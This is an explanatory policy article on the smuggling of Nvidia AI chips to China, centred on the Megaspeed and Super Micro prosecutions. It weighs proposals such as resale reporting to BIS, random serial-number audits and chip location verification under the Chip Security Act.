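Prosecutors allege that Megaspeed could not pass a US server maker's customer checks and that the server maker put a compliance hold on it, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). The indictment doesn't name the server maker, but the Associated Press identified it as Super Micro Computer of San Jose, California.

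| Date | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation | The Business Times |
| February 2025 | Singapore opens its investigation | Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs |
| Late February 2025 | The server maker puts Megaspeed on hold | Inquisitr |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | The Business Times |
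| June 24, 2025 | BIS checks on shipments at Megaspeed | Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | The Business Times |
| February 2026 | Singapore's police find insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive broke the law on declarations | Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs |
| November 23, 2026 | BIS files a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List | Bot Mutiny |
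| December 8, 2026 | The Justice Department unseals the new indictment | U.S. Department of Justice |

Singapore learned that the US was interested in the company only when BIS came to do its check in June 2025. By then the two governments had been separately investigating it for about four months. Singapore had the local declarations, but its police also needed records from the countries where the servers came from and where they ended up.

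The police asked for information about Super Micro and said the company gave them limited cooperation. They raised the matter with US authorities on July 7, 2025, and have repeated the request several times since September 2025. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said in November 2026 that it had still received little help. Its investigation of Megaspeed and six people continues, and none of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

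The server maker's hold could have been a valuable warning to BIS, but the EAR don't generally require a company to tell BIS when it turns away a suspicious customer. US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury Department, normally within 30 days. If server makers had a similar duty, BIS could have learned of the hold in March 2025.

### Seventeen months from the visit to the Entity List

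BIS checked on Megaspeed's chips in June 2025 but didn't move to add the company to the Entity List until November 2026. Sellers now need a license to supply the seven listed companies with anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will normally deny it. In the rule, BIS cites a "significant risk" of diversion but, as Bot Mutiny points out, doesn't say that any diversion occurred.

The delay is hard to blame on missing reports. BIS had been investigating for months, had asked for Nvidia's sales records and had sent officials to the company. It could also have told individual suppliers that sales to Megaspeed required a license, as the government did with Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. According to Stanciuc, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no.

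The government may have had good reasons to wait, since a public listing can warn suspects and several departments must agree to it. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged how the Commerce Department handled restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

### What Nvidia knew

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. When Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on Nvidia's earlier statements that it had no evidence of diversion, he replied, "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

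Huang said Nvidia had become suspicious during a site visit, when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect some servers still in their boxes. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on the no-ship list. Huang also said he first learned in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). His statements are compatible if he suspected Megaspeed in 2025 and later decided he was wrong.

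Public evidence gives him limited support for that conclusion. Stanciuc recounts several of Bloomberg's findings about Nvidia's checks:

- In mid-November 2025, Nvidia said its inventory checks had found everything where it should be.
- In December 2025, it said it had since checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but not how many chips it had found.
- Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data center operators, two of which said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this.
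- Its count of the chips that hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, which it gave to US officials, was 50,000 too low.

Nvidia's count left out the 50,000 chips, perhaps because its partners had kept poor records or had sold through other companies. This doesn't show that the chips are in China, but it considerably weakens the inventory checks. If inspectors find 60,000 chips and their list has 60,000, they will see no discrepancy, even if Megaspeed actually received 110,000.

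The same problem affects the audit that Megaspeed announced on November 12, 2026. The company said it had hired a US law firm to inventory all its chips. The auditors can count the chips in the racks and boxes, but to tell whether any are missing, they also need sources other than Megaspeed to establish reliably how many were delivered.

Nvidia has also given different reasons for ending its sales. Huang pointed to the unopened boxes. Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the call, reported that Nvidia's general counsel told a White House official around August 2026 that the reason was bad publicity.

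### The December indictment

Prosecutors allege that Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive, paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the servers' shipment to China. The other defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Shao and Chang are fugitives.

After the server maker put Megaspeed on hold, Liaw allegedly asked a broker to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers. Some contained chips from Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest generation, according to Farrell (2026), in *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*. At eight chips per server, the order would total more than 8,000 chips. The purchase order would have named a buyer in Japan, a close US partner, but Liaw allegedly texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

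In July 2025, a month after Nvidia's ban, Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order another 256 servers. Inquisitr quotes the message from the indictment but doesn't report whether Shao placed the order.

If prosecutors are right, servers could have gone to China on Megaspeed's behalf even if its own inventory is complete. A server that another company ordered might never appear in Megaspeed's accounts, so Nvidia's inspections can't rule out what the indictment alleges.

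Oreskovic (2026) wrote in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that the indictment appears to be the first official US accusation linking Megaspeed to smuggling. The indictment doesn't accuse Nvidia or Huang of direct involvement. Huang told the Senate that diversion was hard to control because it probably involved Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". That describes the supply chain fairly, but the servers in the indictment were allegedly diverted one step from Nvidia, with the help of a director of one of its own customers.

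### $2.5 billion of servers for one company

The earlier part of the case involves a different buyer. In March 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against Liaw, Chang and the broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Sun pleaded guilty in October to conspiring to violate export controls.

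According to that announcement, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. The manufacturer assembled many of them in the United States, sent them to its own facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to the buyer. The buyer allegedly had them repackaged and sent on to China.

The defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly prepared documents that falsely named the buyer as the end user of the servers, and the manufacturer approved the sales on that basis. A customs declaration for the flight from the United States to Taiwan could have listed the correct model, quantity and value without showing BIS any link to China. The onward shipment from Taiwan needed no US declaration.

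The scheme allegedly moved at least $510 million of servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At $300,000 and eight chips per server, that is about 1,700 servers and 13,600 chips. Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on May 15. The announcement doesn't link the shipments to the rule, but a buyer who expected to need a license after that date would have had a reason to hurry.

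Inspections did not immediately expose the scheme. In August 2025, the manufacturer's inspectors audited a warehouse where the defendants had allegedly set out nonworking replicas of the missing servers. The defendants allegedly used some of the same replicas to prepare for a later Commerce Department inspection and put serial number labels on them. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations. The announcement doesn't explain what first led investigators to the buyer, or whether the Commerce inspectors were fooled.

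### Prosecutions in California and Texas

In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a small company in El Monte, California. ALX had allegedly exported Nvidia H100s and other chips to China without licenses. The company was founded shortly after BIS introduced its chip controls in October 2022. In May 2025, BIS began advising sellers to check whether new customers were founded after October 2022.

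In this case, investigators used customs records to identify at least 20 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. None of those companies appeared to have paid ALX. Bank records showed that the money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including a $1 million payment in January 2024. The customs declarations showed where the goods first went, but investigators needed the bank records to connect the shipments to China.

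A site visit also helped, and it did not require opening any servers. ALX had told its supplier that the chips on an invoice for more than $28 million would go to a customer in Singapore. A US export control officer in Singapore could not find the customer at the listed address or confirm that the chips had arrived.

In the Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department said that between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, falsifying shipping papers to misclassify the goods and hide their destination. BIS can't find such a shipment by searching AES for ".z" if the filer leaves out those characters. When it announced the case, the department reported seizing more than $50 million of chips and cash, but said less about how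 agents first found the company.

Another federal indictment, from March 2026, includes a purchase order dated December 29, 2023 for a specific Super Micro server model. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* identified the model from the number on the order and noted that prosecutors had not charged Super Micro. The order was more precise than a typical customs description, but it was in company files, and the indictment came more than two years later.

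These cases are among six chip smuggling investigations in which the Trump administration had charged 17 people by November 2026, according to the Commerce and Justice departments. Other governments have also brought cases. Singapore charged four people and four companies between February 2025 and July 2026 with offenses including fraud in buying servers. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* also reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers.

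### How many chips have been diverted

The newest large figures come from the Super Micro case, but they set only a rough minimum for the total. At $300,000 per server, the buyer's $2.5 billion of purchases would pay for about 8,300 servers, or 67,000 chips. Prosecutors gave a specific diversion figure only for three weeks in spring 2025, equivalent to about 13,600 chips. The estimate for this one buyer therefore ranges from 13,600 to 67,000 chips, depending on whether it includes only the shipments from those three weeks or everything the buyer ordered.

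In July 2025, the Financial Times estimated from sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the trade that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the previous three months. At an assumed price of $450,000 for a server with eight newer chips, that is about 18,000 chips. Some of them could be in the servers from the Super Micro case, so adding the two figures might count them twice.

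In June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made a broader estimate for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group. They concluded that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They inferred the total from press reports and other partial evidence because nobody had a count of deliveries to compare with a count of chips in use.

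Court cases can't narrow the range much, because nobody knows what share of smuggling investigators discover:

total diverted = chips in known cases ÷ share of diverted chips that investigators find

The known cases don't show what share of diverted chips investigators find, so they can't establish the total. If the cases involve 67,000 chips, the total is 134,000 at a detection rate of one half and 670,000 at a rate of one in ten.

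Estimates also differ in what they count. A chip missing from an inventory may be in Shenzhen, but it may also be broken or in a warehouse. A chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is still in Malaysia. Dollar figures depend on the chip model and the price, which is usually higher on the black market. An estimate in "H100 equivalents" counts one B300 as more than two chips, so it can be much larger than a count of the same hardware.

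Random inspections would give BIS a more direct estimate of the share of missing chips, if it had reliable delivery totals to compare with inspectors' counts. Nvidia's 50,000-chip error suggests that those totals would need checking too.

### How many places BIS can inspect

BIS relies on export control officers at US embassies and consulates for many of its end-use checks. It had about a dozen of these officers in 2025. One, based in Singapore, covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, a region that includes four of the five countries BIS singled out for diversion risk in November 2026.

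Embassy staff and agents traveling from the United States do some of the checks as well. In fiscal year 2023, BIS completed more than 1,500 checks in over 60 countries, which it described as a record. These covered every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts, so only some involved AI chips. The total also doesn't show how thorough the checks were, since a visit to an office with one oscilloscope and a visit to a data center with 2,000 servers can each count as one check.

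Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs described the June 2025 check at Megaspeed as voluntary, but BIS has some leverage because a company that refuses can lose its American suppliers. Under an October 2022 policy, BIS can begin adding a company to the Unverified List if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, and can begin moving it to the Entity List after another 60 days. China became more cooperative, and in August 2023 BIS removed 27 Chinese companies and other organizations from the Unverified List after successful checks.

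BIS doesn't normally publish the results of individual checks. In these cases, the public has learned that an officer could not find ALX's customer and that replicas had been placed in a Southeast Asian warehouse for inspectors to see. The result of the June 2025 check at Megaspeed is not public. A yearly total of satisfactory checks would therefore be hard to interpret, because it could include a check of a staged warehouse.

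BIS has had a tight budget. Congress gave it about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million the year before. The money pays for writing rules and reviewing licenses as well as enforcement, and it is less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

BIS also needs software that can connect its records. In 2022, Gregory Allen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies found that BIS analysts did much of their work with Google searches and spreadsheets. Better tools could have helped them spot a company like ALX, a new firm whose records showed repeated chip shipments to freight forwarders. An analyst who has to look up each consignee by hand may not notice that pattern until the chips are gone.

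### Would more reports have caught these cases earlier?

The case for more reporting is that companies already had much of the useful information. The server maker knew that Megaspeed could not pass its checks. Nvidia's partners knew what they had sold, but the Commerce Department didn't ask Nvidia for its records until May 2025, many months after opening its investigation. If server makers had reported regularly, BIS could have seen Megaspeed's orders growing without first suspecting the company.

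Skeptics can reply that smugglers would lie in the new reports too. The buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly gave the manufacturer false end-user documents, and it could have sent the same documents to BIS. The Texas defendants misdescribed goods on existing forms, and they could also have falsified an added field for the end user.

But a false report can still be useful if an official can compare it with evidence the liar doesn't control. Suppose BIS had received a report that one company in Southeast Asia had 8,300 servers. At 10 kilowatts each, they would need 83 megawatts of power before cooling. BIS already recommends extra scrutiny of data centers with 10 megawatts or more. An official could have asked the local utility or looked at satellite photographs to see whether the company had a site large enough to run that many servers. The officer in Singapore exposed the problem with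 ALX's customer similarly, by checking a false entry against a real address.

Inspections can also fail, because replicas can pass if the inspector only counts boxes and reads labels. The inspector needs to see the machines running and have a list of serial numbers from the manufacturer. Expensive servers that stay in their boxes for months are suspicious in themselves, because their owner is earning nothing from them. Both Nvidia's staff at Megaspeed and the auditors in the Super Micro case visited servers that were supposedly in storage.

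People who would report honestly and people who would lie can also work at the same company. In the Super Micro case, a compliance team tried to enforce the rules while a co-founder on the board allegedly worked around the team. A report from that company could have been accurate or false depending on who prepared it. BIS would have a better chance of catching a false report if the chip maker, the shipping company and the data center each had to report the same servers independently, because all three accounts would have to match for the lie to go unnoticed.

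The evidence suggests that more reporting would have helped in the Megaspeed case before the summer of 2025, and that faster action would have helped afterward. Regular sales reports could have shown BIS how much the company was buying through Nvidia's partners. By the end of June 2025, BIS had already visited the company, Nvidia had stopped selling to it, and Singapore was investigating its declarations. Megaspeed still imported 17,544 more chips that November, and BIS didn't list it for another year.

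## Proposals to track chips after delivery

In the Megaspeed and Super Micro cases, the usual records described the first sale or a buyer named in false papers. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed several ways to track chips after delivery. Owners could report large resales to BIS, inspectors could check serial numbers against a central list, and the chips could respond to signals that show roughly where they are. In December 2026, Congress was close to passing a tracking requirement as part of the annual defense bill. Nvidia had just required some foreign customers to use its own tracking software.

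### Reporting each resale

In June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist proposed a reporting rule for chip resales in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) paper that also contains their smuggling estimate. They argued that BIS and the chip companies don't know how many chips are moving, through which countries, or with whose help, and so can't block smugglers. Companies also have little reason to find out, because criminal penalties apply only to willful violations. A seller that does the minimum checks may be safer knowing nothing about later owners. Most smuggling probably happens after distributors have sold the chips, so stricter checks by Nvidia on its own customers would miss much of it.

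Under the proposal, companies would notify BIS when more than 100 items classified under 4A090 changed owner or location, if a foreign company or place was involved. Grunewald and Fist drafted a new section 743.7 of the EAR, which they modeled on the existing reports for thermal imaging cameras. The previous owner would send BIS any purchase order and a spreadsheet with these details for each item:

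- serial number, product name and classification number
- name, address and telephone number of the new owner, and of whoever owns or runs the site
- expected start and end dates of the transfer
- whether the owner has declared the item lost

The draft counts a move between two buildings of the same company as a change of location. A sale counts as a change of ownership even if the server stays in its rack, and a takeover of the company that holds the chips may count too. Loans and leases don't count as changes of ownership, so a data center could rent all its chips to a Chinese company without filing anything.

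Under the proposal in the paper's main text, companies would have a month to report. The draft regulation sets a looser deadline, the last day of the calendar month after the one in which the transfer occurs. A company that sold servers on February 3 would have until March 31.

### A shipment of 400 servers

Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer sells 400 servers, each with eight H100s, to a locally owned distributor in Manila in January 2027. The sale needs no license, and the servers never pass through the United States, so at present BIS might hear nothing about these 3,200 chips. Under the proposal, the manufacturer would report the sale by the end of February. The distributor then resells the servers to four Philippine companies:

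| Date | Buyer | Servers | Report due if each sale counts separately? | Report due under the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 3 | Company A | 200 | Yes | Yes |
| February 20 | Company B | 90 | No | Yes |
| March 15 | Company C | 60 | No | Yes |
| July 5 | Company D | 50 | No | No |

The draft adds up transfers "over any three-month period". If it counted each sale separately, the distributor could sell half the shipment without telling BIS. The sales to A, B and C come to 350 servers, so the distributor would have to report all three sales. It wouldn't have to report the July sale, because it sold nothing else in the preceding three months. BIS would still know that the distributor had received 400 servers and reported selling 350, and could ask about the other 50.

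The next round of sales would be harder to follow. B, C and D each have fewer than 100 servers. If all three sold to the same smuggler, the smuggler would collect 200 servers, or 1,600 chips, without any of them breaking the notification rule. BIS could close this gap by also requiring a report from any buyer whose total holdings exceed 100 servers.

The gap could be large. CNAS researchers assumed in their smuggling estimate that a typical black-market seller in China moves between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. A front company could supply 100 eight-chip servers per quarter, the most the limit allows, which is about 267 chips a month.

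"Items" is also a poor unit for the threshold. A company that sold 101 plug-in cards with one H100 each would have to report them, while one that sold 100 servers containing a total of 800 H100s would not. The draft leaves out bare chips because they fall under 3A090. Read literally, it also leaves out the many AI servers with ".z" classifications, such as the 5A992.z servers in the specimen customs declaration. A threshold in TPP that covered all these classifications would work better.

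Smugglers may not file reports, but Grunewald and Fist argue that those who don't would risk heavy penalties and being added to the Entity List, which would cut them off from honest suppliers. The reports would also help BIS when only some owners are honest. If the distributor reports its sale to Company C, which secretly sends the servers to Shenzhen, BIS would have 60 serial numbers and the name of the company that should have the machines.

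Insiders could expose false reports, and the same paper recommends a program that pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent. Senators introduced a bill to create a similar program for export controls in April 2025.

Transfer notices would add more information in countries like the Philippines and Norway than in Malaysia and the other four countries that BIS singled out in November 2026, because a local resale in those five usually needs a license already.

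### Checking serial numbers at random

BIS could use the notices to build a registry of serial numbers that records who should have each server and where. Inspectors could then pick servers from the registry at random and ask to see them.

Suppose a share *p* of the listed servers is missing. The chance that one randomly chosen server is present is 1 − p. The chance that *n* chosen servers are all present is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of finding at least one missing is therefore:

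1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share missing | 10 servers checked | 50 checked | 100 checked | 300 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing server, inspectors need to check 59 servers at random if 5 percent are missing, and 299 if 1 percent are. These numbers are almost the same for a company with 5,000 servers as for one with 50,000, so inspectors can check a much smaller share of a large holding. For a small holding, the formula behind these numbers understates the chance because it allows for checking the same server twice, which inspectors don't do. If one server out of ten is missing and they check five, they have a 50 percent chance of finding it, compared with 41 percent by the formula.

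Inspectors should count servers rather than individual chips, because smugglers tend to take whole servers. Checking all eight chips in one server would reveal little more than checking one.

A missing server does not prove smuggling. If 2 percent of a data center's servers are away for repair, inspectors who check 100 at random have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one missing. They would need to see repair and return records before drawing any conclusion.

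How often BIS inspects also matters. If BIS inspected one data center in 20 each year and noticed diversion 95 percent of the time, a smuggler's annual risk of detection would be just under 5 percent. A smuggler might accept that risk for servers worth hundreds of thousands of dollars each.

### When the holder chooses what inspectors see

The formula works only if the owner cannot influence the sample. Suppose a company has secretly sold 400 of its 500 servers. An inspector who picks two serial numbers at random has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one server missing. If the company picks the servers, it can choose from the 100 it still has, and the chance falls to zero.

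Inspectors who choose which machines to check from those in the racks can't select any that are missing. They need to choose from a complete list supplied by someone other than the owner. Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips left out 50,000, so inspectors using it could not have selected any of those chips.

A company can also steer inspectors toward a particular building. Suppose it has 1,000 servers spread equally over ten sites and has removed every server from one of them. If inspectors check 29 servers picked at random from the whole list, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If they visit one random site and check every server there, the chance is 10 percent, and it falls to zero if the company steers them to a site that still has its servers.

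The amount of warning before an audit also matters, because a company with two weeks' notice could borrow servers from another site or prepare replicas with false labels, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objected that the bill mentions "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections can be.

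Inspectors could make cheating harder by keeping secret which serial numbers they had chosen until they arrived, and by reading the chips' identities electronically instead of relying on printed labels.

### Timing a signal to the chip

Location verification would let BIS or a chip designer check where chips are without sending anyone to inspect them. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes to arrive.

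No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second). The signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance in kilometers = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a chip in Johor replies to a landmark in Singapore, about 25 kilometers away, in 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 kilometers of the landmark. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds, so the chip can't be there.

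| Round-trip time | Maximum distance at the speed of light | Maximum distance through optical fiber | Rules out Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km | Yes |
| 4 milliseconds | 600 km | 400 km | Yes |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | Yes |
| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | No |

Light travels through optical fiber at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the fiber distances are more realistic. But radio links can carry a signal at nearly the vacuum speed, so BIS would have to use the larger distances if it wanted proof.

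An owner can delay a chip's reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a reply that takes 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from Johor over a congested connection. Each millisecond the chip spends signing the reply also adds as much as 150 kilometers to its maximum possible distance.

The random number prevents the owner from recording an answer and replaying it later. The secret key prevents another device from answering for the chip. If someone extracted the key, a cheap computer in Singapore could impersonate a chip in Shenzhen.

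Several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. But cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delays, so the result is often accurate only to within hundreds of kilometers. That is enough to distinguish Johor from Shenzhen, but not Johor from Singapore or one data center from its neighbor. Near a border, it may not be enough to show which country the chip is in. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in under a millisecond to prove that a chip was still in Vietnam.

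CNAS recommended that chip designers add location verification to controlled chips by updating their firmware, the basic software that runs a device. Buyers would verify each chip's location within a month of shipment and at regular intervals afterward. If a significant number of chips stopped responding to these checks, the designer would investigate and inform BIS.

### What a location check cannot establish

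A location check can't show who is using a chip or who owns it. The landmark times only its own signal, so the result is the same when a customer in Beijing is using the chip remotely. The chip in Johor would also respond in 4 milliseconds both before and after a company from Shenzhen bought the data center.

A remote location check can't show why a chip fails to respond. A smuggler may have disconnected it from the internet to use it on a private network in China. But the chip may also be in an unopened box, in a broken server, or at a bank that blocks outside connections for security.

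If a designer monitored 100,000 chips and 1 percent were silent each month for harmless reasons, it would have 1,000 chips to investigate each month. If all 3,200 chips sold to one distributor went silent in the same week, that would be a much better lead. The designer would need to know who had bought each chip to notice this, which a transfer notice would show.

Owners of chips already in use would have to install the update, and those with smuggled chips, such as H100s in Shenzhen, have no reason to do so.

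### The Chip Security Act

Members of both houses of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original version would have required location verification on restricted AI chips within six months. Exporters would have had to tell BIS if the location checks stopped confirming that a chip was outside the countries of concern.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. According to the text Rehman quotes, the Secretary of Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips. The requirement would apply to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so it would cover the servers in Manila. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques feasible at enactment.

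The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as an on-site audit. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists statements by companies among the options. The Commerce Department would decide which to require. Its choice matters because a signed reply to a landmark would be new evidence of a chip's location, while a written statement from the buyer would add little to what sellers already collect.

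Congressional leaders decided to attach the bill to the defense bill for fiscal year 2027 as part of a package with two other measures. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The other, the Match Act, deals with chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the package needed on December 3, 2026.

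A senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill on December 8, and the House could vote on it that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). As of December 9, the bill was not yet law, and its final wording may differ from the committee's version.

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the Commerce Department to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features", but it did not commit the department to requiring anything. In October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton's office (2025) sent the department a letter suggesting Malaysia as a place to test software and firmware meant to counter diversion. Cotton proposed that chips with these features might get priority at customs, which would give honest buyers a reason to want them.

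### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, as Megaspeed does. Nvidia says customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia introduced the software in 2025 and says it covers more than 100,000 data center chips. The company will also continue its own site visits.

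The software estimates location from communication delays and from telemetry, the data that servers automatically send about their operation, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that it is free. Nvidia had reportedly already made monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

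A total of 100,000 chips is small for this market. Megaspeed alone may have bought between 107,000 and 160,000. The new requirement should increase coverage, but the announcement mentions only neoclouds outside the United States, not distributors or American cloud companies with data centers abroad. A front company that orders servers and sends them straight to China would never need to run the software.

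The announcement also includes no promise to send BIS chip locations regularly. The phrase "for BIS audits" suggests that customers will produce the information when BIS asks for it. In that case, BIS would still need a reason to audit a particular company, as it does with other records that companies keep themselves.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use software that verifies where their chips are. This weakens the industry's argument that tracking may be infeasible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reported that Nvidia did not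 respond to a request to confirm his account. Nvidia's decision shows that tracking is feasible when the customer cooperates, but not that the software would withstand tampering by a smuggler who controls the server it runs on.

### Cost, privacy, security and lost sales

CNAS argued that transfer notices would be a small burden for most companies, because large sellers already track their products and could automate the reports, while small sellers sell few enough chips to report by hand. This seems right for the distributor in Manila, which would have to fill in a few hundred spreadsheet rows.

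The case for the draft's reporting requirement is weaker for server makers, because the draft counts any move from one address to another, including temporary moves for testing. A manufacturer that assembles servers in one building and tests them in another nearby might have to report thousands of moves every month. BIS would then have to separate these harmless moves from the sales it cares about. Exempting moves between a manufacturer's own registered sites would remove most of the problem.

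BIS would have costs too, because a database of serial numbers is of little use unless staff have time to compare it with other records. Grunewald and Fist wrote that BIS could run their version of the notices within its existing budget. In the same paper, they urged Congress to raise that budget by 64 percent, partly so that BIS could modernize its tools and hire more staff.

The strength of the privacy objection depends on the tracking method. A landmark needs only the chip's signed reply, and under the CNAS proposal the owner would decide when to send one. Telemetry can reveal more, such as how busy the servers are, which a cloud company may not want its supplier to know. A registry would also be sensitive, since thieves and foreign spies could use it to find the most valuable chips. BIS could reduce that risk by restricting access to street addresses.

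Nvidia's main argument in August 2025 was about security. Its chief security officer wrote that building hidden access and "kill switches", which let someone disable a chip remotely, into chips would be a gift to hackers. Location verification doesn't need a kill switch, because the chip only has to report information about itself. But any new firmware can contain mistakes that attackers exploit, and a flaw in a feature on every chip would affect all of them. Outside experts can check a narrow feature more easily than a broad one.

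Lost sales are harder to estimate. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. A year later, after lawmakers moved to add the three measures to the defense bill, the Chinese government denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Buyers in other countries might also prefer Huawei's chips to ones that report to an American company.

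Grunewald and Fist replied in 2025 that American demand was strong enough for Nvidia to redirect sales from risky buyers in Asia to customers at home. This argument holds only while Nvidia can sell every chip it makes. If demand weakened, Nvidia would have more to lose by turning away a customer that refused to be tracked. A legal requirement would at least put AMD and other American chip makers under the same rule, so the customer couldn't avoid tracking by switching to another American supplier.
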